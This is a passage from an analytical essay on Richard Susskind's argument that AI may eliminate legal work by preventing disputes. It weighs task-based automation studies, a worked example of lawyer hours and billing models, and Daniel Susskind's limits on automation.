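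Janet Abbate, a historian of computing, makes a broader complaint in her review of *How to Think About AI* for the journal Metascience. She concludes that Susskind "leaves little room for human agency" (quoted in Naughton 2026, *Abbate on Susskind on AI*), and objects that he never asks readers to imagine AI designed differently or controlled by anyone but giant corporations. This is slightly unfair to his work as a whole, since his 2015 proposal put dispute avoidance in a public court. He also told the American Arbitration Association that whether the state or the market will provide AI dispute resolution is an open question, and he wants in-house lawyers to lead the building of the new systems. But that gives agency to the company's lawyers. Her complaint still applies to the employees, tenants and suppliers on the other side, who would have no say in what the software looks for or what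 happens after a warning.

Susskind's third limit was that clients may not want what they need, but a dispute has two sides and they want different things. The executives he talks to want their lawyers to keep them out of trouble. Suppose an AI agent reads staff messages and warns that a warehouse worker is about to claim for unpaid overtime. The company could check its records and pay what it owes, or it could find a reason to dismiss the worker before they learn they have a claim. Either way, the claim may never reach a tribunal, so someone would have to check whether the worker got the money to know which had happened.

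## What would elimination mean for professional work?

Doing a task that no machine can do protects a worker only while someone needs that task done. For example, court lawyers could lose work even if no robot could argue a case before a judge, because, as Susskind pointed out in 2018, an online court doesn't require speeches.

### Tasks that nobody needs

Susskind criticizes task substitution, which means dividing a job into tasks and asking which of them a machine could take over. Professionals who find that machines can't do much of their work conclude that they are safe. He told Axiom that this conclusion assumes the work itself will stay the same. On the American Arbitration Association's podcast, he complained that some of the most influential studies of AI and jobs are limited to task substitution.

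In his sixth chapter, Susskind cites two well-known studies of this kind. One is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples, to give each occupation a probability based on the skills it requires, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They estimated that about 47% of American employment was at risk. A sketch in Osborne's slides puts surgeons among the jobs that are hard to computerise, because they need fine perception and manipulation. But those skills would not protect surgeons' jobs if preventive medicine removed the need for surgery.

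Ten years later, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs studied generative AI in a similar way, using databases of the tasks in each occupation. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023) estimated that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%. Lewis Silkin's summary of the report (2023) gives its most quoted figure, 300 million jobs exposed to automation worldwide. According to American Action Forum's *AI and the Labor Market*, Goldman expected AI to replace about 25% of tasks but only 7% of jobs. On these estimates, most of the people affected would lose some tasks but keep their jobs, a kind of reassurance that Susskind distrusts.

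Newer measures test AI on whole projects. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index is a much better guide to what AI can do than a list of skills, but it can't measure elimination, because every project in it is one that a client wanted done. The scores would not change if clients stopped needing half of those projects.

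The studies were about what machines could do, not how much work people would want, so this omission is not a flaw in them. They also leave out new work that technology creates, so they could overstate job losses as well as understate them. In *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers*, Lawson concludes from the book that innovation and elimination may threaten jobs more than automation does. Whether they do depends on how many problems prevention stops and how much work prevention itself takes.

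### Counting the hours

Suppose a company's lawyers spend their time only on contract disputes and on preventing them. Their workload is:

*hours = contracts × dispute rate × hours per dispute + hours spent on prevention*

The company has 1,000 contracts, 5% of them lead to a dispute, and each dispute takes 10 hours. All the figures are invented.

| What changes | Calculation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
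| Nothing | 1,000 × 5% × 10 | 500 |
| Automation halves the time per dispute | 1,000 × 5% × 5 | 250 |
| Prevention cuts the dispute rate to 1% and takes 60 hours | 1,000 × 1% × 10 + 60 | 160 |
| Cheap AI complaints triple the rate, while automation halves the time | 1,000 × 15% × 5 | 750 |

With prevention, lawyers still do every task in the disputes that remain. A task-based study would therefore find no automation, even though dispute work has fallen from 500 hours to 100. With cheap complaints, the same study would find that machines do half the work on each dispute, yet the lawyers would be busier than before. When AI halves the time per dispute, total hours still rise if the rate of disputes more than doubles.

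Prevention doesn't always take fewer hours than automation. If the same 60 hours cut the rate only to 2%, the total would be 260 hours, slightly more than with automation alone. The remaining disputes may also be harder, since a missed payment is easier to prevent than a disagreement over what a clause means. If the last ten disputes took 30 hours each, the total would be 360 hours.

### The cancer vaccine

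Susskind imagines a vaccine that reduces the rate of cancer to zero. He chose oncologists as his example because they do so much good, which makes them the hardest professionals to give up.

In 2025 Susskind used the example to criticise American rules on the unauthorised practice of law, which restrict who can give legal advice. He told the American Arbitration Association that lawyers were surviving partly because "the drawbridge has been brought up".

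The vaccine comparison carries over to law quite well as a moral argument, since people don't owe lawyers a supply of disputes, but it works less well as a forecast. Everyone would like to avoid cancer, but a worker with a good claim for unpaid wages may want the dispute if it is the only way to get the money. People also adapt to rules. A landlord who can no longer keep deposits unfairly might add a cleaning charge, and tenants would then argue about that. Legislatures also keep passing new laws, and each one gives people something else to disagree about.

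Susskind's group used fluoride as a comparison in 2015. It is probably a better guide to what would happen to lawyers, because dentists still exist even though fluoride helps prevent tooth decay.

### What could keep people in work?

Susskind himself says the need for legal help is growing. In the example, if prevention holds the dispute rate at 1% and still takes 60 hours, the company would need 4,400 contracts to bring the workload back to 500 hours. That is a lot of growth, but new kinds of claim would also add work.

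Hilborne (2026), in *Agentic AI could become “default doorway” into justice system*, reports a prediction by the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, that AI agents will identify people's legal problems before those people notice them and pursue the matter on their behalf. Susskind's early-warning agents would use much the same ability inside a company. If an agent spots an unlawful deduction from wages, the employer might correct it quietly or a thousand employees might bring claims, perhaps depending on who gets the warning first.

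Technology may also create jobs. The Goldman report noted that new occupations have historically made up for the jobs lost to automation, and account for most long-run employment growth. In an earlier talk reported by Rose, Susskind argued that new jobs may well appear, but machines will eventually take those too.

His son Daniel gives a fuller account in *A World Without Work* (2026), a lecture that shares its title with his 2020 book. Machines substitute for people at some tasks and complement them at others, by raising demand for the tasks people still do. He thinks people who worried about technology in the past usually underestimated the complementing force. He now argues that this force may weaken until work ends in a "withering" of demand for human labour. Elimination would weaken it directly within a profession. Faster document review can make a lawsuit cheaper and so bring a trial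 lawyer more clients, but preventing the lawsuit removes the need for the trial lawyer too.

Daniel Susskind has also described three limits on automation that could leave people with work even if machines were better at everything:

- **Comparative advantage.** Suppose an AI system can review 100 contracts or interview 20 clients in an hour, while a lawyer can do one of either. Each interview costs the system five reviews but costs the lawyer only one. If the system's time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the interviews to the lawyer.
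- **Preference.** Some people want a person to do the work. Chess fans still watch human players, although computers are far better.
- **Moral judgement.** People may believe that a human ought to make certain decisions, such as whether to send someone to prison.

Susskind doubts how far any of these limits on what machines take over will hold. The remaining work might pay too little to live on, tastes could change, and a moral objection may give way if machines get much better results. Elimination raises a different problem, which is that nobody needs the service, and the limits do not protect work equally well in that case.

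Comparative advantage protects the worker more than the profession. If clients no longer need interviews, a lawyer earns nothing from being relatively good at them. The lawyer may be relatively good at something else, but that work could be in another trade and pay less.

A preference for human professionals usually disappears along with the need for them. Someone who would choose a human oncologist over a machine would still rather not have cancer. The same reasoning applies to the evidence that clients want human lawyers. Lawpath, an online legal service, wrote in the Law Society Gazette that it found little interest in a service run entirely by machine, and succeeded by adding human advice. That is a company's account of its own product, but it is consistent with what a solicitor told Susskind at a 2022 conference in Northern Ireland. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Warning*,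 the solicitor said that clients in a crisis want human empathy, not a robot. Both accounts concern people who already have a problem. The exception is work that people want for its own sake, such as a chess match, which doesn't solve a problem that could be prevented.

Moral judgement may survive best, though it would move from the courtroom to decisions about prevention. Rose reports that Susskind makes a possible exception for criminal law, because society may regard human involvement as intrinsically important. If technology prevents a crime, there is no trial to judge, but someone still has to decide which acts to make impossible and whom the software may watch. People who don't want a machine to pass sentence would probably not want it to make those decisions either. This work matters a great deal, but it would employ far fewer people than the courts do.

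### Compete or build

Susskind tells lawyers that they can compete with AI systems or build them. In the earlier talk he said that competing was not "a terrible idea" but went against the grain. By 2025 he was calling it "a daft career plan". He wants young lawyers to learn data science, system design and risk management, which he says law schools hardly teach. He also wants firms to license systems instead of charging for people's time.

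This is good advice for some lawyers, but it can't work for all of them. In the example, 60 hours of prevention replace 400 hours of dispute work, and a second company could probably use the same system with far fewer than 60 additional hours of work. Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, also expects a smaller profession. According to Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, he predicts a better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who will train without AI and then supervise it. Susskind doubts that even supervision will last. He expects that by the early 2030s a human in the loop will be more likely to make the results worse than better.

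Prevention would make it harder to train that cadre. Junior lawyers learn on simple disputes, and those are probably the easiest to prevent.

Susskind told Axiom that for the next two or three years AI in law will mostly mean automation, with lawyers working faster in the same kind of business. He expects the larger change in the 2030s, when people who are not lawyers will use AI to do their own legal work.

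Susskind has previously predicted an earlier date. In Bloomberg BNA's *Richard Susskind on AI, Book Writing With His Son*, he said the move from automation to innovation would be "commonplace in the 2020s". He also told Legal Cheek, in *AI and online courts will flourish and replace 'old ways of working'*, that AI and online courts would replace old ways of working in the 2020s. A German review, beck-aktuell's *Rezension "The Future of Law"* (2026), describes him as fairly self-critical about his record and concludes that his main theses pointed in the right direction, although some forecasts failed.

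The delay has more to do with adoption than with the technology. Susskind now separates the two, and says regulation, culture and money can all slow the adoption of a system that already works. He and Daniel studied eight professions for their 2015 book, and he considers lawyers the most conservative of them apart from the clergy. The sharp rise in the Remote Labor Index since 2025 makes his forecast for the technology look reasonable, but it is little help in predicting when law firms will want to prevent their clients' disputes.

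### Who would pay for prevention?

Clients gain most obviously, since they avoid both the problem and the legal bill. People who could never afford a lawyer may gain even more, because they would have had no help once the problem arose. Owners of the AI systems also gain. Susskind describes a shift from an economy where value comes from human labour to one where it comes from intellectual property. Lawyers who earn their living from disputes lose income, and those who handle routine cases probably lose it first.

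Susskind objects to hourly billing because firms can't sensibly charge for a machine's work in six-minute units. Elimination raises a more basic problem, because a law firm earns money when its clients have disputes. If the company in the example pays an outside firm £200 an hour, the firm earns £100,000 a year from 500 hours of disputes. If the firm does the 60 hours of prevention and bills for them, its income from the company falls to £32,000.

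Hourly billing also discourages automation, but a fixed fee solves that. If the firm charges £2,000 per dispute, it still earns £100,000 for 50 disputes when AI halves the work, and it keeps the savings. This fits Susskind's remark, reported by Rose, that many elite firms privately see AI as a way to raise profits within their old structure. But a fixed fee per dispute gives the firm no more reason to prevent disputes than hourly billing does. If prevention left only ten disputes, the firm would earn £20,000 from them, plus whatever it charged for prevention.

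A fee per contract would work better. If the company paid £100 a year for each contract, whether or not a dispute followed, the firm would earn £100,000 and want as few disputes as possible. It would also bear the cost of a year with many disputes, as an insurer does. The client would probably ask for a discount once disputes became rare. This example supports Susskind's warning to lawyers that "the competition that kills you doesn't look like you", because a newcomer with no income from disputes has less to lose by offering such a deal.

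In-house lawyers should have the best incentives to prevent disputes. They earn a salary whether or not there is a dispute, and the executives above them want to stay out of trouble. Susskind expected them to force law firms to change, and he told Axiom that if he had made a fundamental mistake in his work, it was to think they would push much harder than they have. Prevention may be even harder for them to take up. A general counsel who halves the legal bill can show the board the saving, but after a year without disputes, they would have to explain what the money spent on prevention had achieved.
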